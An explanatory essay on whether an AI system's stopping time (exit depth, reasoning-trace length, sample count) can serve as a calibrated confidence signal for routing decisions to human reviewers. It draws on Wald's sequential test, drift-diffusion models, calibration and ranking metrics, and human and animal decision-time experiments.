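# Stopping time as a confidence signal for deferring AI decisions to human review

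## What would it mean for a stopping time to be a calibrated confidence signal?

Some decision procedures take in evidence piece by piece and answer as soon as they have enough. Statisticians have studied these procedures since Abraham Wald's sequential test of the 1940s, and AI developers now build them into their systems to save computation. The running time varies from case to case, and a natural guess is that harder cases take longer, so the running time may be a clue to whether the answer is right. If that guess holds, the people who run these systems can use the running time to pick out the answers that a person ought to check.

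Dulac-Arnold, Denoyer and Gallinari (2011), in *Text Classification*, trained a program to assign topics to a document while reading it one sentence at a time. In their worked example, the program reads two sentences of a four-sentence document, assigns the topic "cocoa", reads a third sentence and stops before the fourth. Suppose an operator runs such a classifier on 200 news reports a day and employs one reviewer, who has time to check 20 of them. If the 20 were chosen at random, the reviewer would spend most of the day checking correct answers. The operator would rather send the reports that the classifier probably got wrong, and one easy way to guess which those are is to pick the reports on which it read furthest before stopping.

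### Thresholds, stopping times and deferral

A *sequential sampling rule* is a procedure that takes in evidence one step at a time and stops when a set condition is met. The condition is usually a *threshold*, or bound: the amount of evidence or confidence at which the rule stops. The *stopping time* is the step at which that happens. Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, write it down for a language model that works through a long document to answer a multiple-choice question:

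τ(X) = min { t : π(X≤t) ≥ λₜ or t = t_max }

Here X≤t is the part of the document that the model has processed by step t, π is a confidence score (the model's highest answer probability, for instance), λₜ is the threshold at step t, and t_max is the end of the document. The rule may use only what has come in by step t, so "stop at the sentence after which the label never changes again" does not define a stopping time, because applying it requires reading further. Under the second condition in the formula, a case can stop at t_max without ever having reached the threshold. The latest stops therefore mix answers that reached the threshold late with answers given only because the document ended.

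*Terminal confidence* is the probability the system gives its answer when it stops. A stopping threshold makes it less useful for sorting answers. If the classifier stops once its confidence reaches 0.9, every report on which it stops before the deadline has a terminal confidence of at least 0.9, and many will be just above it, even if one took two sentences and another took thirty. The stopping times still vary, though this variation may not carry any information about errors.

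The stated probability may also be unreliable. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on the same images. The five-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

*Deferral* means passing a case to a human reviewer instead of acting on the system's answer. Reviewers are scarce, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models cases as queueing for the same experts, so the downside of deferring another case depends on how many are already waiting.

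### Four clocks in AI systems

The news classifier gets its evidence gradually as it processes the text. Many AI systems have the whole input from the start, and their steps are steps of computation. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026), which is about stopping partway through a long text, treats stopping a computation early as the same problem with steps counted differently. Four such ways of counting steps are in use.

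The first kind of stopping time is the number of layers a neural network uses before it answers. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, and an early-exit network answers from an intermediate layer when its confidence there is high enough. This number depends heavily on the confidence threshold. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), the exit rate on arithmetic text was 50.4 percent under a single threshold safe for seven kinds of text, and 96.4 percent under a threshold fitted to arithmetic.

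A looped network reruns the same layers, so its stopping time is measured in loops. In *LEV*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) built one that picks among fixed options without writing any text. On one benchmark it averaged 1.2 loops on easy questions, 2.4 on standard ones and 3.0 on hard ones, although its stopping rule had no access to the difficulty labels. *Exit depth* is the layer or loop at which a network stops computing and answers.

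For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, we can measure time by *trace length*, the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) before the final answer. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested trace length as a measure of confidence. It is a stopping time only in a looser sense, because the model's training determines when the text ends and nobody sets an explicit threshold.

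The last clock counts whole answers. An operator can put the same question to a model repeatedly and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes an adaptive version, in which a function of the running tally returns 1 when the counts suffice to identify the model's most likely answer and 0 when sampling should continue. The *sample count* is the number of answers drawn before the rule accepts one. *CITE* (2026) observes that easy questions often settle after a few samples, while hard ones stay ambiguous for longer. Even after a question settles, the model's most likely answer can be wrong.

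### The accuracy-by-time curve

Whichever clock the operator reads, the object of interest is the *accuracy-by-time curve*, written a(t): the share of right answers among cases that stopped at step t. In symbols,

a(t) = P(answer is right | τ = t).

The table gives invented results for two news classifiers, A and B, each run on 200 reports. A and B stop the same number of times in each time bin, and each gets 160 reports right.

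| Sentences read | Reports | A: right | A: wrong | A: a(t) | B: right | B: wrong | B: a(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0.85 | 78 | 2 | 0.975 |
| 6–10 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 11–20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 22 | 18 | 0.55 |
| 21 or more | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.70 | 6 | 14 | 0.30 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 | 160 | 40 | 0.80 |

Both curves fall, so in both systems a late answer is less reliable than an early one. That is not enough to call the stopping time a good confidence signal, because "good" covers at least three properties, and A and B share only one of them.

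### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between a stated probability of being right and the observed share of right answers. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A stopping time is a count, not a probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it until someone assigns a probability of being right to each value. A stopping time is therefore a calibrated signal when the operator has a curve a(t) that assigns these probabilities and is correct for the cases now coming in.

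The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins, takes the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bins' sizes:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. Take the shares in the table as exact. An operator who quotes 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 for A's four bins has an ECE of zero, and so does one who quotes B's own column for B. Now let the operator use B's column for A by mistake. The gaps are 0.125, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and the weighted average is 32/200, or 0.16.

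It is easy to use the wrong curve, because the right one can change while the system stays the same. Song and colleagues set a confidence threshold for their looped network using labeled questions from its training sources. When the network stopped after one loop, it got 94.8 percent of questions from those sources right, but only 78.9 percent of questions from new sources. In the notation above, a(1) dropped by about sixteen points, even though the stopping time was the same and the stated probability was almost the same.

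A guarantee about the average does not determine the curve either. Ringel and colleagues tuned one stopping rule so that at most 10 percent of all answers would be wrong when the model stopped early but right if it read to the end. The rule met that target overall, but the share tended to exceed 10 percent among the questions where it stopped soonest.

### Ranking

To fill the reviewer's 20 slots well, we instead need wrong answers to come late more often than right ones do. The standard measure of this is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence (here, an earlier stop) than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Ties count as half, a convention that *Evaluating Persistent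 Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out and that matters a good deal when a clock has only four values.

Classifier A has 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which makes 6,400 pairs. The right answer stopped in an earlier bin in 2,852 pairs and in a later bin in 1,772, and the other 1,776 pairs tie. So

AUROC = (2,852 + 1,776/2) / 6,400 ≈ 0.58.

The same count for B gives (5,000 + 960/2) / 6,400, about 0.86. Classifier A is perfectly calibrated and its curve falls at every step, but its stopping time ranks answers only a little better than chance. Most of A's errors are in the early bins because most of its cases are there.

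The extreme case is a flat curve. If a(t) were 0.80 in every bin, the operator would know exactly how reliable every answer was but have no reason to check one before another. Devic and colleagues give the example of a model that states 70 percent confidence on everything and is right 70 percent of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, which is why they prefer AUROC. Real systems show milder versions of this problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration and the ranking of errors in 80 language models and found that good calibration did not necessarily come with good ranking.

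A model can also rank cases well while giving badly wrong probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, with an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change. But a surgeon who believed the new probabilities would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

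### Usefulness

A signal is useful when acting on it lowers total loss. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) measures this separately from the other two properties by reporting how many errors a review step catches and how many escape it, alongside AUROC and ECE. The 20 latest reports from A contain 6 errors, so 34 escape review. A random 20 would contain 4 on average, so choosing reports by stopping time catches two more. The 20 latest from B contain 14 errors.

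Whether catching 6 errors justifies the reviews depends on how much an uncaught error costs relative to a review. If a review costs 1 unit, an uncaught error costs 3, and the reviewer never errs, checking A's latest 20 costs 20 units and saves 18, a small loss, while checking B's latest 20 costs the same and saves 42. Van Calster and colleagues conclude more generally that no AUROC value makes a model "useful", because AUROC doesn't account for the costs of different mistakes.

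Whether deferral improves accuracy also depends on how accurate the reviewer is. In *System Switch* (2026), a slower reasoning model takes over a fast model's least confident decisions on 600 held-out questions. Choosing which decisions to defer by confidence beat choosing at random only for the fast models whose confidence was informative. One of these was a fast model trained on the task, but deferral never raised accuracy above what that model achieved alone, because the slower model was less accurate. Deferring to a human reviewer who does worse than the system on the deferred cases would also fail to improve accuracy, however well the signal ranks those cases.

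### What an operator would gain

A stopping time is attractive as a confidence signal because the model already produces it. Asking a model to state its confidence requires changing the prompt, and measuring disagreement among repeated answers requires generating extra answers. Trace length requires neither, and Devic and colleagues propose it as a standard baseline because collecting it requires nothing extra.

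Using a stopping time as a signal also requires no access to the model's internals. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of developer documentation, customers cannot see the reasoning text, but each response comes with the exact number of reasoning tokens, which may range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Exit depth is also a single whole number, although an outside customer has it only if the provider shares it. Customers must also place some trust in a provider's sample count, because it reflects the stopping rule only if, as *Strategic Self-Consistency* specifies, the provider generates exactly as many answers as the rule prescribes.

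The curve a(t) is the harder part to obtain, because estimating it requires past cases with known answers. With a correct curve, the operator can forecast the result of a review policy before adopting it. For B, checking the 20 slowest reports should catch about 14 errors and miss 26. For A, the forecast is 6 caught and 34 missed, and the operator might well decide to use the reviewer's day differently.

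## What does decision time reveal in Wald's test and the drift-diffusion model?

An operator usually has to estimate the curve a(t) by counting right and wrong answers in past cases. Wald's test is simple enough that we can derive the curve instead. In the basic version, the curve is flat, so an answer that took a hundred steps is just as reliable as one that took six.

### Wald's test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test as a way to choose between two hypotheses. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and the task is to find out which. After each toss the test updates the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the tosses so far are under 0.6 than under 0.4. A head multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a tail divides it by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns this product into a running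 sum:

Sₜ = Σ log [ p₁(xᵢ) / p₀(xᵢ) ]

Here p₁(xᵢ) and p₀(xᵢ) are the probabilities of the i-th toss's result if the coin's probability of heads is 0.6 or 0.4, respectively. Each head adds 0.405 to the sum and each tail subtracts 0.405. The order of the tosses doesn't affect the sum, which depends only on the lead (the number of heads minus the number of tails).

The test has an upper threshold U and a lower threshold L for the likelihood ratio. It answers "0.6" when the ratio reaches U, answers "0.4" when the ratio falls to L, and calls for another toss as long as the ratio is in between. The user wants to limit two error rates: α, the chance of answering "0.6" when the truth is 0.4, and β, the chance of answering "0.4" when the truth is 0.6. Wald's formulas turn these into thresholds:

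U = (1 − β) / α  and  L = β / (1 − α)

The argument behind them uses the test's actual error rates, α′ and β′. Each toss sequence that ends at the upper threshold is at least U times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.4. The probabilities of these sequences add up to 1 − β′ under 0.6, the chance of a correct "0.6", and to α′ under 0.4. So 1 − β′ ≥ U·α′, which means that α′ is at most 1/U. The same sum over the sequences that end at the lower threshold gives β′ ≤ L·(1 − α′), so β′ is at most L. If the ratio always lands exactly on a threshold, the inequalities become equalities, and solving them for U and L gives Wald's formulas.

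The ratio usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, which statisticians call *overshoot*. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the formulas still keep the sum of the two error rates at or below α + β, but either rate alone can exceed its target. If both targets are 5 percent, each error rate is at most about 5.3 percent. A user who needs both limits to hold can set U = 1/α and L = β, but the test will then need some extra observations.

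In our coin example, the extra observations come from overshooting the threshold. For 5 percent errors, Wald's upper threshold is 19. A lead of 7 heads gives a ratio of 17.1, which is too low, and a lead of 8 gives 25.6. The test therefore runs until the lead is 8, and its error rate is 3.8 percent, which is lower than the user required. Fischer and Ramdas adjust the running ratio so that it cannot overshoot, which lets the test stop sooner and keeps the error guarantee.

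They also give a second proof of the error bound. If the coin's true heads probability is 0.4, the likelihood ratio is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. Each toss multiplies the ratio by an expected factor of 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (1/1.5) = 1. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a chance of α of ever reaching 1/α, so the bound holds even if the ratio is checked after every toss.

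Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whichever hypothesis is true.

### A coin of known difficulty

Now let the test stop as soon as either side leads by 6, and suppose that both kinds of coin are equally common. A sequence that stops at step t with heads ahead has (t + 6)/2 heads and (t − 6)/2 tails. Its probability is

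0.6^((t+6)/2) × 0.4^((t−6)/2) if the coin favors heads, and

0.4^((t+6)/2) × 0.6^((t−6)/2) if it favors tails.

Dividing the first by the second cancels everything that involves t and leaves (0.6/0.4)⁶ = 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. These are the odds that the answer is right, so the accuracy is 11.4/12.4, or 0.919. Six heads in a row give these odds, and so do 53 heads and 47 tails, because 47 of the heads cancel against the 47 tails.

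The mean duration is also easy to calculate. Each toss moves the lead toward the right side by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. At the end, the lead is 6 toward the right side with probability 0.919 and 6 toward the wrong side otherwise, which averages to 5.03 toward the right side. Dividing by 0.2 gives about 25 tosses. A majority vote over a fixed number of tosses would need nearly 50 for the same accuracy, so the test that Wald and Wolfowitz proved optimal needs roughly half as many on average here.

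So a(t) = 0.919 at every t at which the test can stop. The stopping time is therefore calibrated but useless for choosing what to review, because right and wrong answers have the same distribution of stopping times, which makes its AUROC exactly 0.5. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (Dörpinghaus, Roldán and colleagues, 2015) proves the same for observations with any symmetric noise, if the two hypotheses are equally likely and the test ends exactly on one of two symmetric thresholds.

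More data improves accuracy if somebody else decides when to stop. A majority vote on this coin is right 68 percent of the time after 5 tosses, 85 percent after 25 and 98 percent after 101. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, explain that if an experimenter interrupts a learner at a time unrelated to the evidence, later answers are better. A learner who chooses when to stop will stop early only when the early evidence happens to be strong, which works against the benefit of more data. For a coin of known bias and a fixed lead, the two effects cancel exactly, so accuracy does not depend on when the learner stops.

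Terminal confidence is equally uninformative in this test, because every answer comes at the same odds. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, a review of how people judge their own decisions, raise this as a difficulty for models of confidence. If confidence is just the amount of evidence at the moment of choice, and that amount is always the same, people should be equally confident in every choice. But their confidence varies, so it must depend on something more.

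### The continuous version

The *drift-diffusion model* is what Wald's test becomes when the observations are very small and arrive very fast. The lead turns into a continuously moving quantity,

Z(t) = δt + α√2·B(t),

where δ is the *drift*, the average rate at which evidence builds toward the right answer, B(t) is Brownian motion (the continuous limit of a random walk), and α is now the size of the noise, no longer an error rate. The process stops when Z reaches b or −b. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, analyzed six models of choice between two alternatives and showed that all but one reduce to this model, which gives the fastest decisions possible for a given accuracy.

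Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, give formulas for its accuracy and mean decision time, with the drift scaled to 1. For a general drift they become

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−δb/α²))

mean decision time = (b/δ) × (1 − e^(−δb/α²)) / (1 + e^(−δb/α²))

Raising the bound b makes answers slower and more accurate, while raising the drift makes them faster and more accurate. The formulas work quite well even for the coin, whose steps are not small. Each toss has drift 0.2 and variance 0.96, so α² = 0.48, and with b = 6 the model predicts an accuracy of 0.924 and a mean of 25.4 steps, compared with exact values of 0.919 and 25.2.

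The independence of time and correctness carries over too. Mervyn Stone, who helped bring Wald's test into psychology, proved it for a version with discrete steps in 1960. Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making*, proved a more general version for continuous evidence. Among all the runs that end with a particular answer, the decision time has the same distribution whether that answer is right or wrong. In the notation of information theory,

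I(H; T | D) = 0,

where H is the truth, T the decision time and D the decision. Once an observer knows the answer, learning how long it took adds no information about the truth. If the bounds and the two hypotheses are also symmetric, right and wrong answers have the same time distribution overall, as they do for the coin.

The condition "once an observer knows the answer" matters when the thresholds are unequal. Suppose the coin test answers "heads" when heads leads by 8, but "tails" when tails leads by only 4. A "heads" answer is then right with probability 0.962 and a "tails" answer with probability 0.835, at any step. Only "tails" answers are possible at steps 4 and 6, so a(4) = a(6) = 0.835. Once "heads" answers also occur, the overall curve climbs toward 0.92. An operator who looked only at stopping times would conclude that slow answers are more likely to be right. The answer already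 contains all of this information, so sorting the "tails" answers by time would not show which are more likely to be right.

Overshoot also disturbs the result a little. If the evidence comes in chunks of varying size, how far it passes the threshold can depend on the step at which the test stops, especially in the first few steps. The odds at stopping then depend on that step too. Dörpinghaus and colleagues show that this effect becomes small when the thresholds are large compared with a single chunk.

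### Mixing easy and hard cases

So far, the coin's bias was known to be 0.6 one way or the other, but real cases differ in difficulty. Suppose half the coins favor one side with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.52, and we still stop at a lead of 6. For the harder 0.52 coins, the odds of a right answer are (0.52/0.48)⁶ = 1.62, an accuracy of 0.618. They take about 35 tosses on average, compared with 25 for the easy ones.

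Within each group, time still has no relation to correctness. But time does carry some information about which group a coin belongs to. To find out how much, write p for the probability of the favored side and q for 1 − p. The chance that a coin stops at step t is

N(t) × (pq)^(t/2) × [ (p/q)³ + (q/p)³ ],

where N(t) counts the toss sequences that first reach a lead of 6 for heads at step t without having reached a lead of 6 for tails. N(t) is the same for easy and hard coins, so it cancels when we divide. The bracket is 3.671 for easy coins and 2.058 for hard ones, and their ratio is 1.784. Among the coins that stop at step t, the odds of easy to hard are therefore

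1.784 × (0.24/0.2496)^(t/2).

The fraction in parentheses is about 0.96, so every two additional tosses shift the odds about 4 percent toward "hard". The accuracy a(t) is the average of 0.919 and 0.618, weighted by the shares of easy and hard coins.

| Step t | Odds, easy to hard | Share easy | a(t) | Share of all cases that last at least this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.59 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
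| 20 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

Accuracy now falls as stopping time increases, as the natural guess predicts. It falls slowly and never drops below 0.618, because a case that has gone on forever is certain to be hard but not certain to be wrong. Most cases also stop before accuracy has fallen much, and the AUROC of the stopping time is only about 0.55. Among 200 such coins, about 46 answers would be wrong. If a reviewer could check 20 cases, the slowest 20 would contain about 6 wrong answers, compared with 4 or 5 in a random 20. Wrong answers take 33.6 tosses on average and right ones 29.3, a small difference compared with the spread within either group.

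The signal would be stronger if the hard cases were harder and the easy cases easier, and the derivation sets no limit on how strong it could get. It is limited here because stopping times vary widely even among coins of the same difficulty. By chance, some easy coins take 60 tosses and some hard ones take 6.

The falling curve also suggests that the stopping rule leaves some of the evidence unused. An observer who knew about the mixture would give a lead of 6 at step 100 a probability of 0.68, as in the last-but-one column, rather than 0.919, and might keep tossing. If the rule stopped only when this probability reached 0.80, its answers would be right about 80 percent of the time at every step, and the curve would be flat again. The required lead would then have to rise from 6 at the start toward 18 in very long runs. Dörpinghaus and colleagues interpret decision times in the same way: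 if T is informative about the truth after D is known, the device did not use everything in its evidence. For an operator, the stopping time is therefore most useful when the system's own confidence ignores difficulty, and least useful when that confidence is already good.

The same question arose in psychology. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* recounts that the simple diffusion model has trouble fitting data in which errors and correct responses differ in mean time. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff let the drift vary randomly from trial to trial. High-drift trials then produce quick, correct responses, while low-drift trials produce slow responses with many errors, as the hard coins do. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability in the Diffusion Decision Model?*, ask whether systematic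 variation could replace the random variation. If it could, and if its source were measurable in advance, one could sort cases by difficulty directly and rely less on decision time.

### Head starts and fast errors

Variation can also produce the opposite pattern. In this example, the coins again all have a bias of 0.6, but each run begins with a head start of 3 for one side, chosen at random regardless of the truth. The test is right with probability 0.98 if the head start favors the correct side, but only 0.71 if it favors the wrong side, because the wrong threshold is then only 3 steps away. Most errors therefore come from runs that began close to the wrong threshold, and those errors tend to happen quickly.

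The accuracy-by-time curve a(t) now rises from 0.77 at step 3, the earliest possible stop, to 0.79 at step 9 and 0.89 at step 21. It approaches 0.92 in long runs, as the effect of the head start fades. A reviewer who checked this system's slowest answers would therefore be checking its most accurate ones.

The head start does harm because it is arbitrary. If it instead reflects real prior knowledge, a head start of 3 goes to the side that is favored in 77 percent of cases (odds of 1.5³). The accuracy is then 0.919 at every step, as before, and the mean duration drops from 25 tosses to 17. Nguyen and colleagues derive the general version for a sequence of related decisions. In their model, an ideal observer begins each decision with a bias toward the previous answer, which saves time without changing the accuracy of the next decision.

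Donald Laming, Stephen Link, and Ratcliff and Jeffrey Rouder introduced random variation in the starting point into the diffusion model to account for fast errors. In simulations for *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, removing variability in both drift and starting point eliminated the difference between the average times of correct and incorrect responses. *The diffusion model visualizer* quotes Ratcliff and Rouder on a pattern that required both kinds of variability, in which errors were slower than correct responses when accuracy was moderate and faster when it was extreme.

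A single rule, such as "check the slow decisions", may not work for every system, because the same model produces slow errors or fast errors depending on which quantity varies more. An observer cannot tell which kind a system makes from the stopping times alone, and needs cases with known answers to find out.

### Thresholds that move

The threshold itself may change over time. The counting argument for the coin still works as long as the required lead at each step is the same for heads and for tails, because every sequence that stops with heads ahead then has a mirror image that stops at the same step with tails ahead. The odds of a right answer at step t are 1.5 raised to the lead when the test stops. The answer is right with probability 0.919 at a lead of 6, 0.835 at a lead of 4 and 0.692 at a lead of 2. A test that requires a smaller lead over time therefore has a falling a(t), even if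 every coin is equally difficult.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, the published successor to their 2015 working paper, prove this for the drift-diffusion model. With a fixed drift and symmetric bounds ±b(t), accuracy rises with time if and only if the bound rises, falls if and only if the bound falls, and stays constant if and only if the bound is constant. The odds of a right answer at time t are

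e^(δb(t)/α²),

the same expression as before with b(t) in place of b. Their proof has to show that the history before time t makes no difference. The bounds are mirror images, and once we fix where the process ends up, the distribution of the paths leading there no longer depends on the drift. The coin has the same property: given that 100 tosses contained 53 heads, every order of those heads and tails is equally likely, whatever the bias.

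A deadline is the most abrupt case of a falling threshold. Suppose the coin test must answer by step 60 and picks whichever side is ahead, guessing if there is a tie. With a 0.6 coin, about one run in twenty is still undecided at that point, and these forced answers are right only about 69 percent of the time. Runs that finish before the deadline are right 91.9 percent of the time, regardless of when they stop. AI systems often have a similar limit, such as the end of a document, the last layer or a cap on tokens. Checking the cases that reach the limit may therefore be worthwhile even if decision time doesn't help sort the rest.

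If the threshold moves and the difficulty varies too, both effects contribute. Fudenberg and colleagues work this out for drifts drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 2σ₀². The sign of the drift determines which answer is right, and its size determines how easy the case is. What decides the direction of the curve is now the product

b(t) × σₜ,  where σₜ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + t/α²).

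Accuracy falls, rises or stays constant as the product of the bound and σₜ does. Since σₜ shrinks with time, accuracy falls if the bound is constant, which is the continuous counterpart of the mixed coins. To keep accuracy level, the bound would have to grow roughly with the square root of time. Unless it grows faster than that, slow cases are more likely than fast ones to have a small drift.

### The best rule when the drift is unknown

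Fudenberg and colleagues work out whether a sensible decision-maker would choose a falling threshold. In their model, a person chooses between two options of unknown value, and the person's prior belief about each value is a normal distribution with variance σ₀². The person continuously observes noisy signals about both values, at a cost of c per unit of time. The payoff is the value of the chosen option minus the cost of the time spent.

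If the person knows how far apart the two values are but not which is higher, the problem is the same as Wald's, and the best bound is constant. If Z is still near zero after a long time, the person concludes that the evidence so far was noise, and is in the same position as at the start.

A person who doesn't know the difference draws another conclusion from the same experience: the options are probably about equally good. It then makes little sense to go on paying to tell them apart. Additional signals also change the person's mind less and less, since a good deal of evidence is already in. The best rule is to stop when the estimated values differ by more than an amount k*(t), which falls steadily to zero. The corresponding bound on the signal, b*(t), goes to zero at the rate 1/t, and for large t it is close to

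b̄(t) = 1 / ( 2c · (1/σ₀² + t/α²) ).

b*(t) can rise before it falls, as it does with σ₀ = 1.8, c = 0.02 and α = 2. In that case, if the same pair of options came up repeatedly, accuracy would rise with decision time for a while. But the product b*(t) × σₜ never increases, so accuracy across many different choices drawn from the person's prior never rises with decision time. The proof assumes that the person's prior about how hard the choices tend to be is correct, though Fudenberg and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold approximately if the prior is only slightly wrong.

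In this model, stopping time is an ideal confidence signal. When a person stops, their own probability of being right is Φ( b*(t)·σₜ / (√2·α²) ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only t varies from case to case, so anyone who knows the bound and the prior can calculate the person's final confidence from the stopping time, and that confidence is calibrated. With σ₀ = α = 1 and c = 0.05, the approximate bound gives an accuracy of about 0.60 for choices made at time 8 and 0.54 for choices made at time 15.

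Late choices also matter least, because a mistake between two nearly equal options does almost no harm. For an AI classifier, however, a wrong topic label on a difficult report may do just as much damage as one on an easy report. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss a variant that fits this case better, in which the person knows how much harm a mistake would do but not how strong the signal is. John Bather showed in 1962 that the best bound in this variant also goes to zero, at the rate 1/√t. Even when a mistake would be very harmful, the person eventually stops sampling, because a long stretch without a verdict suggests that more sampling would not produce one. In this variant, late answers are the least reliable and just as harmful when wrong, so they are good candidates for review.

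We have to measure a(t), because a well-designed system need not have a falling curve. Fudenberg and colleagues show that any finite bound is optimal under some schedule of penalties for time, at least if stopping is possible only at a finite set of times. A rising bound, with late answers more reliable than early ones, may be the right choice for someone whose penalty for each additional moment shrinks as the decision continues.

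The cost of time causes another problem when results from several systems are pooled. In their model, a decision-maker with a higher cost c stops earlier and is no more accurate at any given stopping time. In the coin example, suppose one system stops at a lead of 2 and another at a lead of 10. The first takes about 4 tosses on average and is right 69 percent of the time, and the second takes about 48 and is right 98 percent of the time. Within each system, accuracy doesn't change with stopping time. In the pooled results, accuracy rises with time because almost all the fast answers come from the first system. The same problem occurs if an operator changes a system's threshold halfway through the year and then analyzes the whole year's records together.

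## Do the decision times of people and animals track their accuracy?

Nobody sets the threshold at which a person or an animal decides, so we need experiments to find out how accuracy changes with decision time. In most experiments, slow answers are less reliable than fast ones, but sometimes they are more reliable. The decision time that best separates correct answers from wrong ones also varies by task.

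### Opting out for a sure reward

The closest laboratory counterpart of deferral is a task that lets the decision-maker decline to answer. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, gave two rhesus monkeys this option. A monkey watched a cloud of dots, some moving together to the left or right and the rest moving at random, and later reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. A correct report earned a drink, and a wrong one led to a short time-out with no drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at this target always earned a drink, about 80 percent as large as the one for a correct report. The monkey did not know while watching whether the third target would appear, so it had to judge the direction on every trial.

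A monkey trying to drink as much as possible would take the sure reward whenever its chance of being right was below about 0.8. An operator similarly weighs the cost of a review against the expected cost of an error. Over 150,558 trials, the monkeys opted out more often when the motion was weak or the viewing time short. At almost every motion strength and viewing time, they were also more accurate when they declined the sure reward than when it was not offered. Their accuracy at a given difficulty would have been the same in both cases if they had opted out only because a display looked hard. The difference remained when the experimenters repeated the same sequence of dots, so the monkeys were responding to something that varied within their brains.

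In this experiment, the monkeys were more accurate and opted out less often when they viewed the stimulus longer, the opposite of what one might guess. But the experimenters set the viewing time, between 100 and 900 milliseconds, so the monkeys, like a learner interrupted by someone else, did not choose when to stop. The experiment is good evidence that an animal can tell which of its answers to withhold, and it leaves open whether the times animals choose for themselves carry the same information.

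In Kiani and Shadlen's model, the monkey opts out by taking a sure reward when its probability of being right is too low. That probability depends on both the accumulated evidence and the time it took to accumulate. The researchers fitted three parameters to the monkeys' accuracy on trials where the sure reward wasn't offered and to how often they opted out. The model then predicted accuracy on the trials where the monkeys declined the sure reward, accounting for 95 percent of the variance.

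### Elapsed time as a cue

In *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014), six people watched dots drift up or down and chose when to answer. They answered by looking at one of two horizontal bars and could not opt out. The bar they chose indicated the direction, and where they looked along it indicated their certainty, from a guess at one end to full confidence at the other.

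Wrong answers took 13 to 65 percent longer than right ones, depending on the person. At any given motion strength, people were less certain of their slower answers, and this held even among their errors. Kiani and colleagues fitted an accumulation model to the response times alone, without regard to which answers were right, and it predicted each person's accuracy well. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, every subject's more confident decisions were both faster and more accurate.

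These correlations do not establish that people use time itself, because weak evidence could make them both slow and unsure. Kiani and colleagues therefore added time without adding information. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, they played the preceding frames backward for 160 milliseconds, which roughly canceled the evidence from those frames. The five participants answered about 223 milliseconds later on average. Their accuracy did not detectably change, in a test that could detect a drop of 4.5 percentage points, but their certainty fell by about as much as expected from the longer time. People thus treated even an artificial delay as a sign of a hard case.

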